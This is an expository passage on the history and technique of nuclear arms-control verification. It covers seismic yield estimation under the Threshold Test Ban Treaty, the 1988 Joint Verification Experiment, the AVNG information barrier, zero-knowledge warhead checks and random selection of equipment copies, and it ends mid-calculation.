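In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts with the narrower task of working out how countries could exchange seismic data in common formats. The group left governments to decide whether anyone had broken a treaty. It then tested its procedures with real stations. In the first trial, in 1984, the participants mainly exchanged measurements taken from their records, such as the arrival time and strength of each wave. In the second, in 1991, they also exchanged the recorded waveforms. A country with the waveform can repeat the measurement itself instead of accepting another country's readings, like those the delegations of 1959 had argued over for weeks.

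The group planned a third trial for 1995. Richards and Zavales describe one design for it, with about 20 arrays and 30 single stations. Its designers expected it to detect events down to magnitude 3 to 3.5 in much of Eurasia and North America. In 1959 Romney had expected the much denser Geneva network to detect events only down to about magnitude 4 to 4.5. One unit of magnitude is a tenfold difference in wave size, so the new design was expected to detect events whose waves were about a tenth the size.

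The trials led to the monitoring system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. Ola Dahlman, who chaired the group from 1982 to 1996 and then led the treaty organisation's work on verification for ten years, describes the system in UNIDIR's *Arms control verification* (2010). It consists of 321 stations in more than 90 countries, which pick up sound waves in the ground, the oceans and the air and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. All the data go to a centre in Vienna, which analyses them and passes everything on to the member states.

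States that share data can still disagree about whether verification is good enough, and Dahlman too leaves that judgment to each state. During the treaty negotiations, someone proposed defining adequate verification as verification that "satisfies all concerned". The group did well to keep this question out of its technical work, but it was also luckier than the scientists of 1959, because it had two decades to work and its last two trials took place as the Cold War was ending or after it was over.

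### Why a 150-kiloton limit was hard to check

Washington and Moscow had meanwhile agreed on a limit that required them to measure explosions as well as detect them. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 banned underground tests of weapons with yields above 150 kilotons. Both governments said they would observe the limit from 1976, but the US Senate did not consent to ratification until 1990.

Seismic stations around the world could easily detect an explosion of that size. To estimate its yield, seismologists first worked out a magnitude from the P-wave, the fastest seismic wave, which travels through the Earth in much the same way as sound travels through air. van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, give the formula:

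m = log(A/T) + C

A is the largest movement of the ground in the first few seconds, in nanometres. T is the time in seconds that one cycle of the wave takes, and C corrects for the distance to the station. Seismologists averaged the result over many stations and converted it into a yield with a second formula:

m = a + b log Y + bias correction

They obtained a and b from past explosions of known yield. The American values came from tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, and they did not fit the Soviet sites. The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the seismic energy. The rock under the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is old and cold and transmits that energy well, so the same bomb looks much bigger there.

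Richards and Zavales quote later formulas for typical explosions at the two sites, which show the size of the problem. With m as magnitude and Y as yield in kilotons, the formula is m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y for Nevada and m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y for Semipalatinsk. An explosion at the legal limit of 150 kilotons produces a magnitude of about 6.08 at the Soviet site. Putting that magnitude into the Nevada formula gives a yield of about 470 kilotons, more than three times the limit.

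American seismologists had known about this bias since the 1960s. When they applied the Nevada formula to Longshot, an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska in 1965, they got 300 kilotons. But in 1976 the US Air Force began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons, and the Carter administration protested privately to Moscow. A year later the Air Force's scientific panel accepted that the estimates needed a correction, but recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested, to avoid underestimating any Soviet test. The smaller correction made false accusations more likely. From 1981 to 1990 American administrations repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

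Some critics thought the correction was the mistake. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the Carter administration had introduced it to avoid confronting Moscow, and that the many high readings from one part of the Soviet site indicated real violations. The timing was convenient, but the Longshot test had shown the same effect on American territory more than ten years earlier. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests could have central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, and that the same methods put about as many American tests over it. A country that tests right up to the limit can be expected to produce some readings above it.

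Officials also misdescribed the random error. They gave the accuracy of the seismic method as a "factor of two", meaning that 95 per cent of readings of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Witnesses from the Department of Defense told Congress that a test which measured 150 might really be 300, as if the whole range were available for cheating. In fact a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of reading 150 or lower, and it was equally likely to read 600 or higher. Two such tests would both have escaped about once in 1,600 attempts. Seismologists could also combine several kinds of wave. If each of n independent methods has an uncertainty factor of K, the combined factor is

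F = K^(1/√n)

Combining three methods, each uncertain by a factor of two, reduces the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.5. It does not reduce the bias, however, because the methods may all be wrong in the same direction. To correct the bias, seismologists needed to calibrate the Soviet site with explosions of known yield. The 1974 treaty required each side to hand over data on two past tests from each distinct testing area, but only once both had ratified it. Senators held back partly because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests, yet the data that would have helped could not be exchanged under the treaty until they approved it. The two sides did not exchange the data until 1988.

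### The private stations of 1986

Scientists outside government were the first to get instruments into the Soviet Union. The US government had come close in 1979, when it offered to set up an American seismic station at Obninsk, near Moscow. The Soviet government accepted a few months later, but by then the Soviet army was in Afghanistan, and new US export controls covered the equipment.

In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The two organizations installed three temporary stations around the Semipalatinsk test site during a Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests. Soviet teams set off chemical explosions of known size nearby to help calibrate the area. One station, 255 kilometres away, clearly recorded an explosion of only ten tons, even though waves from a large earthquake near New Zealand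 were arriving at about the same time. The project was reciprocal, and the partners planned to detonate up to 15 tons of TNT in Nevada in April 1988, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S., Soviet Scientists to Work Jointly at A-Test Site in Nevada*.

The stations showed that Moscow would accept American instruments close to one of its most secret sites, which years of official talks had not achieved. They also produced the first high-frequency recordings from the area, though seismologists still disagreed about how much these would improve monitoring across the rest of the country. The stations could not settle the argument over the 150-kiloton limit. A ten-ton explosion gives some information about how well the local rock carries seismic waves, but a bomb at the limit is 15,000 times larger.

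American officials made little use of the opening. In July 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 seismic stations in the Soviet Union. The White House rejected the idea, although officials were complaining at the time that seismologists had no hard data on Soviet yields. A university consortium, IRIS, went ahead instead. In April 1988 it set up a joint programme with the Geological Survey and the Soviet Academy, and by 1993 it had eleven stations running across the former Soviet Union. A comparable number in the United States sent data to Russia. This history comes largely from van der Vink and Paine, who both had a stake in it because van der Vink worked for IRIS and Paine for the NRDC. The Office of Technology Assessment, which had no such connection, agreed that stations inside the Soviet Union would improve monitoring.

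### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Reagan administration preferred a different method called CORRTEX. Before a test, the monitor drills a hole about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb and lowers an electrical cable down the new hole. The shock wave from the explosion crushes the cable from the bottom up and short-circuits it. Electronics at the surface record how quickly the cable gets shorter over a few thousandths of a second. A stronger explosion makes the shock wave expand faster, and a formula based on American tests converts the wave's speed into a yield.

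This method infers the yield from the movement of rock, although Reagan called it a "direct" measurement. It does avoid the problem of hot or cold rock thousands of kilometres along the path. But at a depth of about 700 metres, a one-metre error in the distance between bomb and cable shifts the estimate for a 150-kiloton test by about 50 kilotons. The analyst also has to choose which part of the recording to use. For a 62-kiloton American test in granite, a window of 4.5 milliseconds gave an average of 110 kilotons, while one of 3.7 milliseconds gave 60. An analyst who knows the rock can pick the right window, but on a rival's territory the host has to supply that knowledge.

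The administration claimed an uncertainty factor of 1.3 for CORRTEX, based on four trials in Nevada. The Office of Technology Assessment found that seismic methods already achieved 1.3 in Nevada and could do about as well at the Soviet site after calibration. Seismometers can also be used to monitor for secret tests, whereas CORRTEX works only when the host announces a test and lets the monitor drill beside it. Some American officials saw this limit as an advantage, and the people who know most about a method may also have an interest in which treaty it can verify. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, wrote in 1988 that opponents of a complete test ban welcomed the time spent on a method that would be useless for verifying one. Van der Vink and Paine suspect that Soviet weapons scientists liked CORRTEX for the same reason.

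In December 1987 the two governments agreed to compare their methods on one nuclear explosion at each side's test site, with both sides measuring both explosions. They had developed their methods separately and would now test them together. In a statement on the day of the first explosion, Reagan said he hoped to give the Soviet Union the information it needed to accept routine use of CORRTEX, the American method (Reagan Library, 1988).

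Preparing the explosions took months of work at both sites. When a huge American military transport plane landed near Semipalatinsk, a nearby resident reportedly asked whether this was war. Soviet officials let the American team bring its own drilling rig, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. In Nevada, having Soviet scientists at the test site caused tension among workers there, according to the UNLV Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Troy Wade* (2004). Wade took part in the negotiations and found them intense and demanding.

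The American explosion, Kearsarge, was on 17 August 1988. It cost $25 million, and its only purpose was to demonstrate the measurements. According to the Washington Post, CORRTEX measured between 155 and 163 kilotons, which was over the treaty limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismometers had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield, and pointed out that the Americans' favoured method showed them violating the treaty. American officials said the test was clearly below the limit, which is possible because, with an uncertainty factor of 1.3, a reading of 163 kilotons is compatible with a true yield as low as 125. But the United States had for years accused Moscow of likely violations on the basis of estimates with larger errors.

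The Soviet explosion followed on 14 September in the Shagan River area of the Semipalatinsk site. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, estimated its yield at 113 kilotons from surface waves and body waves, using calibration curves that seismologists had derived before the experiment. One explosion at each site could expose a gross error in either method but could not establish how accurate each method usually is.

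Outsiders could not check the comparison properly because the US government refused to release the official yields. Van der Vink and Paine report that Moscow had given permission, while the former American ambassador to the talks said the two sides had never agreed on a release. Some independent evidence came in 1989, when a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests. For four of them, a station in Norway had recorded a type of wave that travels through the Earth's crust. All four measurements fell within the 30 per cent margin that the administration claimed for CORRTEX, which supports the case for seismic methods, though four tests is a small sample.

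In June 1990 the two presidents signed a new verification protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which allowed both methods. For tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, the monitoring country could take CORRTEX-type measurements at the site and record from designated seismic stations inside the host's country. It could also send inspectors to tests above 35 kilotons. The protocol included rules for choosing between identical sets of equipment. The Senate unanimously consented on 25 September, and the treaty entered into force that December.

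### Did the experiment bring about ratification?

Accounts that draw on the participants credit the experiment with the treaty's success. *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, says that comparing the methods was meant to make the protocol possible, that the protocol was meant to lead to ratification, and that this is exactly what happened. Events did happen in that order. Reagan had made better verification a condition of ratifying, and he had named CORRTEX as the method he wanted. His administration or its successor probably would not have sent the treaty to the Senate without some demonstration that the Soviet Union would accept CORRTEX.

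However, the experiment removed an obstacle that the White House had largely created; it did not supply a missing technical capability. The Nixon and Ford administrations had accepted a factor-of-two uncertainty because repeated tests would have revealed any Soviet programme large enough to matter. In May 1988, three months before Kearsarge, the Office of Technology Assessment published its finding that seismic methods could match CORRTEX.

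Politics had also changed a great deal before the first cable went into the ground. The James Martin Center's own *Joint Verification Experiment* calls the project a product of the thaw that followed Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985. The inspections that Moscow accepted in 1986 and 1987 were part of the same thaw. A Soviet foreign ministry official told Paine in 1990 that Moscow had gone along with the American approach to testing to avoid offending Washington, because it wanted agreements on strategic weapons and on conventional forces in Europe. That is one official's recollection, but it fits how easily Soviet negotiators accepted a method they had not proposed.

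The treaty had also become easier to ratify because its 150-kiloton limit now restricted neither government much. Both sides had tested large warheads heavily before the limit took effect in 1976, and more accurate missiles had since reduced the need for high yields. The Soviet Union had stopped most of its testing by 1990 and carried out its last test that October.

The political thaw therefore explains why both governments wanted an agreement, and the experiment would not have happened without it. The experiment helped them reach that agreement by giving both weapons establishments a procedure they had tried on their own territory and could defend at home. Even with the thaw, ratification without the experiment would probably have had to wait for an American president willing to rely on seismometers.

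Several of the scientists valued the contact with their counterparts. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists was the main result, more important than the monitoring procedures. Those contacts grew into two decades of cooperation between the two countries' weapons laboratories. In 2013 both governments sent delegations to Nevada to mark the 25th anniversary. In 2018 neither government marked the 30th, and the veterans exchanged letters among themselves.

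## Designing and building an instrument both sides accept

A warhead is harder to measure than the nuclear explosions of 1988 because the instrument needs an information barrier that reveals only an agreed yes or no. Russian and American laboratories spent more than a decade working on one such instrument, the AVNG, and Britain and Norway designed another.

### From detector to lamp

Such an instrument reports yes-or-no properties called attributes. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) lists three for a container said to hold plutonium from a weapon: plutonium must be present, the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 must be below 0.1, and the mass must be above an agreed threshold. The ratio matters because weapon-makers use plutonium with little plutonium-240, while plutonium from power-reactor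 fuel usually contains much more.

The measurement starts when the host puts the sealed container into a shielded chamber. A germanium crystal beside the container produces an electrical pulse for each gamma ray it absorbs, and an analyser sorts the pulses by energy. Each plutonium isotope emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, so peaks at those energies show that plutonium is present. The relative sizes of the peaks give the isotope ratio, r.

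Gamma rays are a poor guide to mass, because a thick piece of metal absorbs most of those from its interior. Neutrons escape more easily, and tubes of helium-3 around the chamber count them. Plutonium-240 nuclei sometimes split by themselves and release several neutrons at once, so the number of neutrons that arrive in bunches gives an estimate of the mass of plutonium-240, m. Ignoring the rarer isotopes, the total mass of plutonium is

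M = m × (1 + r) / r

Suppose the parties have agreed on a threshold of 3 kg, an invented figure. The instrument measures 0.2 kg of plutonium-240 and a ratio of 0.05, so the plutonium mass M is 0.2 × 1.05 / 0.05, or 4.2 kg. The computer compares 4.2 with 3, sends a single "yes" through a one-way link to the lamp outside, and erases the rest. The monitor sees a green light and learns only that the container holds at least 3 kg of plutonium.

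A threshold well below an item's true mass avoids false accusations and reveals little about that mass, but it also leaves room to cheat. With a threshold of 3 kg and a standard error of five per cent, an honest 4.2 kg item will almost never read below the threshold, but an honest 3.1 kg item will do so about one time in four. If a host secretly removed 0.8 kg from each 4.2 kg item, each would still get a green light 99 times in 100. From a hundred items the host would collect 80 kg, ten times what the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. The threshold also has to stay fixed, because a monitor that could keep changing it would soon find the true mass by trial and error.

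An item can have all three attributes without being a warhead, since a plain ball of weapons-grade plutonium would pass. The instrument can instead compare each item with a template, which is a stored measurement of a known warhead. A template is more specific, but the instrument has to store a secret, and the monitor needs a way to know that the original warhead was genuine.

### The Trilateral Initiative

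The three attributes come from the Trilateral Initiative, a project that the United States, Russia and the IAEA started in September 1996. Both countries had plutonium from surplus weapons and wanted the IAEA to be able to confirm that this material was never used in new ones. In 1993 the United States had put two tonnes of plutonium under IAEA inspection, but it could withdraw the material at any time. The IAEA's usual measurements would also have given inspectors design information that the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers to share.

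Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the project, describes in *The Trilateral Initiative* how the parties chose what to verify. The least ambitious plan was to accept only plutonium that the owner had already converted into unclassified forms. Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo report in *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* that the parties thought this would be slow and expensive. The most ambitious plan was to follow each warhead from when it came off its missile, which would have exposed too many secrets. The parties settled on accepting plutonium still in classified shapes, without trying to prove that it came from a warhead. They looked for a measurement that could not pick up anything secret, found none, and chose to measure attributes behind an information barrier.

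The working group also had to decide who would supply the instrument. Mayhew (2021) explains in *Verification Is Possible* that if the IAEA had supplied it, each state would have examined the equipment by methods it did not disclose. A state that rejected the equipment might have kept it and given no reason. If the state accepted it, the IAEA would have had to check it again for tampering. The working group therefore agreed that both states and the IAEA should design, make and test the equipment together, and continue to authenticate it together once it was in use.

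Technical experts from the three parties began work in December 1997, and by 2001 they had provisionally agreed on a specification. The computers would have no hard drives. They would store programs in memory that nobody could rewrite, and secret data only in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. If anyone opened the instrument during a secret measurement, a separate circuit called the "security watchdog" would cut the power.

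American experts had meanwhile built two prototypes and demonstrated them in June 1999 and the summer of 2000. Both had intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when the barrier also hid the diagnostic information, so the engineers spent a lot of time looking for the causes. Langner and colleagues suggested giving the host a private display of error codes, connected through a one-way device so that the host could not use the connection to tamper with the instrument. This would make repairs easier but give the monitor another component to check.

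The initiative ended before anyone had built the three-party instrument. In September 2001 the American and Russian ministers and the head of the IAEA still committed their organisations to completing a verification agreement. A year later the American and Russian governments declared the study a success and closed it. Shea blames the new Bush and Putin administrations, which were less interested than their predecessors, and a separate US-Russian plutonium agreement that had drawn attention away.

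The two countries also disagreed on practical matters. According to Cliff and colleagues, the United States wanted to submit whole pits, the plutonium cores of warheads, while Russia wanted to melt its pits into two-kilogram balls first. Russia's representative at the IAEA asked Moscow for permission to negotiate an agreement and did not get it. Mayhew adds that the parties had not settled how to authenticate the equipment, who would pay, or when the IAEA could stop monitoring material. One unofficial estimate put the cost at $10 million a year. That is small compared with the cost of a weapons programme, so money alone probably did not stop the project.

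In its final report, the working group said it had found no technical problem that would prevent verification. That was optimistic, because the parties had not yet authenticated any instrument together. Still, Mayhew thinks the parties could probably have settled their remaining differences with more time, and the later work on the AVNG supports him on the measurements. He also thinks calling the project a feasibility study made it easier to start but too easy to abandon.

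### Building the AVNG

The two countries' weapons laboratories kept working on the instrument even though there was no agreement under which to use it. VNIIEF, the Russian nuclear weapons laboratory in the closed city of Sarov, built it under a contract with Los Alamos. The United States paid for it, according to Smith and MacArthur's *AVNG* (2019).

| Task | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Initial design and specification | American, Russian and IAEA experts |
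| Funding | United States |
| Detailed design and construction | VNIIEF, with support from Los Alamos and Livermore |
| Software for analysing the measurements | VNIIEF, adapting programs from Livermore and Los Alamos |
| Plutonium test sources | Russian facilities, under a separate US-Russian contract |
| Operation during the demonstration | VNIIEF, with American observers |

*Progress of the AVNG System* (Budnikov, Bulatov and colleagues, 2005) reported that VNIIEF had made the main units but was waiting for Los Alamos to export the measuring equipment. VNIIEF assembled the complete system only in 2009, more than eleven years after the experts' first meetings.

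The AVNG filled a shielded metal room about 3.7 metres long. Its neutron detector had 164 helium tubes in three rings, and the designers calculated that it would detect about 30 per cent of the neutrons from plutonium in its container. VNIIEF first tried to build the control electronics from individual components, with more than a hundred signal lines running to the two small computers, but the electronics were unreliable. Razinkov, Kondratov and colleagues describe in *The Design and Implementation of the AVNG Measurement System* how the laboratory switched to commercial modules, each with a single well-defined function.

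The AVNG had an open mode and a secure mode. In open mode, which was only for unclassified test sources, an external screen showed the full measurements. In secure mode, the monitor saw only the lamps. Containers for test sources had two grooves, and the instrument could enter open mode only if its optical sensors detected them.

A monitor can learn something about secure mode from tests in open mode only if the instrument measures the same way in both. Otherwise the host could build a machine that measured test sources accurately but turned every lamp green for secret items. *AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010) explains how the designers dealt with this. One computer took the measurements. A second read the groove sensors and controlled the lamps, but it could not send information to the first, which therefore treated every container alike. This is a good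 design, but the monitor still has to establish that the machine in the room follows it, because one undocumented wire from the groove sensors to the measuring computer would defeat it.

### Three days in Sarov

VNIIEF demonstrated the AVNG in June 2009. The instrument and the plutonium were in a secure area, and the American observers sat in a conference room elsewhere on the site, connected by telephone. Each afternoon they watched a video of the morning's measurements. *AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, 2010) describes attempts to confirm that the video was real. The Americans handed over unpredictable objects, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for them in that day's recording. They also telephoned to ask the operators to smile and wave at the camera, and they chose one of the sources to be measured.

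The mass threshold was 2 kg. The instrument gave the correct lights for each of the three plutonium sources that the operators measured.

| Source | Plutonium present | Ratio below 0.1 | Mass above 2 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 kg, ratio 0.07 | Green | Green | Green |
| 1 kg, ratio 0.07 | Green | Green | Red |
| 1 kg, ratio 0.25 | Green | Red | Red |

It also gave the correct result for an imitation source that emitted neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. On the last day the operators filled in the grooves on one container so that the instrument would treat it as secret, and measured it in secure mode. They then opened a door during secure operation, pressed the emergency stop and switched off the power. The AVNG shut down as designed each time.

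These were easy cases for the detectors. The laboratories had also made a 2 kg source with a ratio of 0.10, exactly at both thresholds, but Kondratov and colleagues do not describe measuring it during the three days. Testing it would have given better evidence of how often the instrument is wrong near the thresholds. The imitation source was also an easy test of whether the instrument could be fooled, since its gamma rays did not match those of plutonium.

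The baggage tags and telephone calls were good evidence that the Americans were watching a recent recording of the AVNG, but much weaker evidence about what was inside the machine. The observers also drew confidence from having discussed the design with their Russian colleagues for years and from recognising the components.

### How joint was the AVNG?

Smith and MacArthur call the AVNG jointly developed, but MacArthur and colleagues were more careful in an earlier Los Alamos paper, writing that the project explored some issues of joint development "rather than being a true joint development". The Americans shared the specification and much of the design work, but the Russians built and operated the machine.

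In *Joint Development*, MacArthur (2011) suggests why the sharing stopped there. Design is mostly discussion and paperwork, so two laboratories can do it together. Building is harder to share when the machine has to stand in a secret Russian facility. The other side may be able to watch, build a copy at home, or pick parts at random from a collection. Testing needs several kilograms of plutonium, which is difficult to move and which few people are allowed to approach.

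MacArthur concludes that joint development helps to answer "Could it work?" but not "Is it working?", and he also warns of a false sense of security. American engineers who had gone through the Russian drawings could tell that a machine built to them would measure plutonium correctly, but not whether a particular machine still matched the drawings on the day of an inspection.

The project took eleven years even though the engineers met twice a year in the early stages, held monthly conference calls and could e-mail each other freely. Luke, who worked on it at Livermore, still thinks they should have talked more (*AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, 2010). Many people left during the project, and their replacements had to catch up. Luke also attributes some of the delay to budgets and policymakers. The eleven years are therefore a poor estimate of how long the engineering has to take,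 but they do show how slowly a joint project can move when neither government urgently needs it.

Luke says the work succeeded partly because the task was narrow. The partners had already agreed on three attributes and assumed all of them needed protection. If the Russians had first had to work out which measurements were secret, they could not have let the Americans into the discussion. He therefore recommends that each country study the general problems alone and start designing with its rival once the two have defined what they want to verify.

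### Britain and Norway

Britain and Norway first designed their information barrier to detect cobalt-60, a radioactive metal unrelated to warheads. They chose this substitute so that both teams could discuss every technical problem freely.

Britain and Norway divided the work more evenly than the AVNG's builders did. Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment and two Norwegian institutes each built a prototype from a joint design. Each prototype consisted of a germanium detector and a battery-powered box of standard electronic parts. The inspectors could ask the host to replace any module, then take the removed one away and examine it. After a measurement, they could still take every module except the one that had processed the data.

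Both prototypes worked in a 2009 exercise in Norway, in which the countries swapped roles. Norwegians played a nuclear power dismantling a bomb, and the British played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. Cobalt stood in for the bomb's plutonium. Norway and the United Kingdom report that the host supplied all the equipment used in the high-security area, and its staff took all the measurements there while the inspectors watched. The players did not authenticate this equipment during the exercise, but assumed that both sides had already approved it.

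Plutonium was more difficult than cobalt. In 2012 the partners tested the device on samples of a few hundred grams at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, and then had to change the analysis to improve its accuracy. In 2014 they tested the new version on standard samples and used the results to estimate how often it would wrongly pass or fail an item. By 2015 it could identify weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory. Norway and the United Kingdom regarded interpreting a result from an unknown item in a working facility as an open problem.

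When allies test an instrument together, their failures are more useful to rivals than their successes. If allies cannot write a clear procedure or find an intermittent fault, rivals are unlikely to find it easier. But when allied inspectors accept a green light, they may do so partly because they like and trust their hosts. Results about detectors apply to rivals whether the trial succeeds or fails, because plutonium emits the same gamma rays whoever owns it.

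The work with Norway also provides little evidence about reciprocity. Norway had no warheads for Britain to inspect, so Britain could not expect to be the monitor on the next visit, as the United States and Russia each could.

The AVNG is closer to the case of two rivals, because each side had real secrets to protect from the other, but conditions were unusually good. The laboratories had been working together since the test-site experiments of 1988, one government paid for the work, and no treaty depended on the result. Nobody had anything to gain by cheating on a measurement of plutonium that the two sides had ordered for the purpose. Rivals who want a more realistic trial should have a separate team try to get a false item past the instrument, and reward it for succeeding.

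### Design rules

The host and the monitor want much the same things from a design, although for different reasons. MacArthur and colleagues started with one list of design principles and, for each party, crossed out those that mattered only to the other. Most of the principles remained on both lists.

- Simplicity and minimal functions. Each extra feature is another place to hide a transmitter or a switch, and more for both sides to check.
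- Separate modules with simple connections. An inspector can test one module at a time and see what passes between them.
- Inspectable parts and no black boxes. The ban covers procedures as well as mechanical and electrical parts.
- Complete documentation. An outsider should be able to build a copy from it.
- No secrets when the power is off. This protects the host, and it also makes it easier to let the monitor examine the machine.

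The host cares more about faults that could release a secret, and the monitor cares more about tamper-evident enclosures.

In practice, the rules can conflict. Leaving out diagnostic functions made the American prototypes simpler to check but harder to repair. The commercial modules in the AVNG made its layout easy to understand, but neither laboratory had designed the chips inside them. The AVNG also relied more on software to control access to information than earlier American systems had. Luke noticed that the Russian engineers were more comfortable with software solutions than their American colleagues were. Partners may therefore have to agree on what kind of evidence each will accept before deciding what counts as simple.

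Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2001) points out that the monitor also has to be sure a system has no hidden features. This is especially difficult with modern processors, which contain billions of transistors too small to see with an ordinary microscope. Altering a few of them could be enough to change a result.

This is why Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser, who had earlier worked on an open-hardware computer for checking warheads, turned to old chips. In 2019 they presented a prototype information barrier built around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II home computer. The 6502 has only a few thousand transistors, and enthusiasts have photographed and mapped the whole chip. They also argue that nobody making these processors decades ago could have expected them to be used in a warhead inspection, so nobody had a reason to add a secret switch.

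That argument depends on the chip really being old. A state could make a new chip and print an old date on it, so the parties would still need to open some samples and compare them with the published map. A 6502 is also slow. It can compare simple gamma-ray measurements with a template, but the AVNG's combined analysis of gamma rays and neutrons would be much harder to run on it. An old processor also doesn't remove suspicion of the detector, the amplifier or the power supply. But a simple yes-or-no check doesn't need a faster processor, and using an old one makes the instrument easier to inspect.

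### Zero-knowledge methods

With an information barrier, the monitor has to trust electronics that have handled a secret measurement. Physical zero-knowledge methods avoid recording the secret. The name comes from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method of this kind for warheads in 2014. The operators send a beam of neutrons through the item towards a grid of detectors. Dense parts stop more neutrons, so the counts would normally form a picture of the inside. To prevent this, the host secretly gives each detector a starting count before the measurement. Suppose the parties have agreed on a final count of 1,000, and 640 neutrons would reach a certain detector through a genuine warhead. The host preloads that detector with 360. A genuine warhead then brings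 every detector to about 1,000, and the picture is blank. If a fake lets 740 neutrons through at that point, the detector ends at about 1,100. A count of 1,000 typically varies by only about 32 either way, so a difference of 100 is unlikely to be due to chance.

The random variation is the same as for any ordinary count of 1,000, so it reveals nothing either. The detectors can be tubes of gel in which neutrons produce visible bubbles, so they need no computer chip that either side might distrust.

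A dishonest host might preload the detectors to suit a fake warhead. To guard against this, the method also uses a reference warhead that the monitor already accepts as genuine. The host prepares two sets of detectors, and the monitor decides at random which set to use with which warhead. If the host has preloaded one set to suit the fake, that set has an even chance of being placed behind the reference warhead, which would expose the cheating. The chance of escaping detection in n independent rounds is (1/2)ⁿ, or about three per cent after five rounds. In 2016 Sébastien Philippe, Goldston, Glaser and Francesco d'Errico tested the idea on arrangements of aluminium and steel cubes and could tell different arrangements apart without revealing the reference one.

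Such a method reduces what rivals have to build together, because the monitor can examine the detectors after the measurement without learning a secret. But it needs a genuine reference warhead, and the difficulty of authenticating one was among the reasons the Trilateral Initiative chose a less ambitious goal. An honest host can also reveal secrets by mistake. If the warhead is slightly out of place, the counts no longer cancel out and part of the picture appears. The same happens if the monitor learns the starting counts, because it can subtract them. Attribute measurements are cruder, but they need no reference warhead and tolerate small errors in position.

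In 2025 researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy published a scheme that combines an interactive zero-knowledge protocol with deep learning, in which a computer program learns to classify items from examples. According to the South China Morning Post, they trained the program on simulated neutron measurements of genuine nuclear components and decoys. A polyethylene wall with 400 holes stands between the item and the detectors and scrambles the neutron pattern to hide the item's shape.

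A trained network may recognise decoys that a simple threshold would miss, but it fits badly with the rule against black boxes, because both states can read every number in the network and still be unable to explain why it accepts an item. Whoever trains it might also teach it to accept a decoy with a particular mark. Two states could make such tampering harder by producing the simulated examples together, training identical networks separately and checking that the results match exactly. They would still have to test whether a network trained on simulations works on real warheads, which would require measurements that the host is trying to keep secret.

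## Checking shared equipment for hidden functions

Two states that design an instrument together know what it is supposed to do, but they cannot determine from the drawings whether the finished machine in the host's building also does something else. Only one side can be the last to inspect a machine in private, so examining a single machine will not satisfy both.

### The Los Alamos procedure

MacArthur and colleagues get around this problem by making several copies of the instrument. Their procedure has six steps.

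1. Joint development. The two states design the instrument together.
2. Host certification. The host examines several finished copies in private and approves them for use near its secrets.
3. Random selection. The monitor picks one copy for the inspection and one or more others to take home. Any left over go into storage as spares, under the seals of both parties.
4. Off-site examination. In its own laboratory, the monitor can do whatever it likes to the copies it took. The simplest test is to check whether they match the documented design exactly.
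5. Joint functional testing. Both parties try out the selected copy in the host's facility, probably shortly before the measurement.
6. Use. The selected copy measures the warhead.

The host is the last to examine the copy of the equipment that goes near the warhead. The monitor never opens that copy, but it opens others that the host certified at the same time, when the host could not know which ones would go to a foreign laboratory. These copies have never measured a secret item, so they contain no secret data.

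Older treaties contain parts of this procedure. The inspection rules of the INF Treaty and of START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, let the host examine inspectors' equipment to make sure it could not do anything unconnected with the inspection. The 1990 protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty added rules for choosing between identical sets of equipment. Under these treaties, the monitor brought the equipment and had little reason to doubt it. The Los Alamos procedure covers the harder case where the host has had the copies to itself.

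Functional testing is a weak point. A tester would normally check the instrument on a radioactive source it had not measured before. Here the source would be several kilograms of plutonium in a building that the host controls. MacArthur and colleagues found it hard to think of a way to put a source in the instrument without the host knowing which one it was. A rigged instrument could therefore work correctly during tests but not on warheads. They suggest using a pulse generator to imitate the detectors' signals, which would test everything except the detectors.

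Custody is also a problem, because the monitor has to be sure, inside the host's own building, that nobody swaps or opens the selected copy before it is measured. If the host can get past the seals, random selection achieves nothing.

MacArthur and colleagues also assume that both governments are committed to the agreement. A check for tampering matters most when one of them is not, so the case of a dishonest host is worth examining.

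### What random selection catches

Suppose that there are ten copies and the host has altered three. The monitor uses one and dismantles two. If dismantling always reveals an alteration, the monitor misses the tampering only when both dismantled copies come from the seven good ones. The chance that it catches the host is therefore

1 − (7/10 × 6/9) = 0.533

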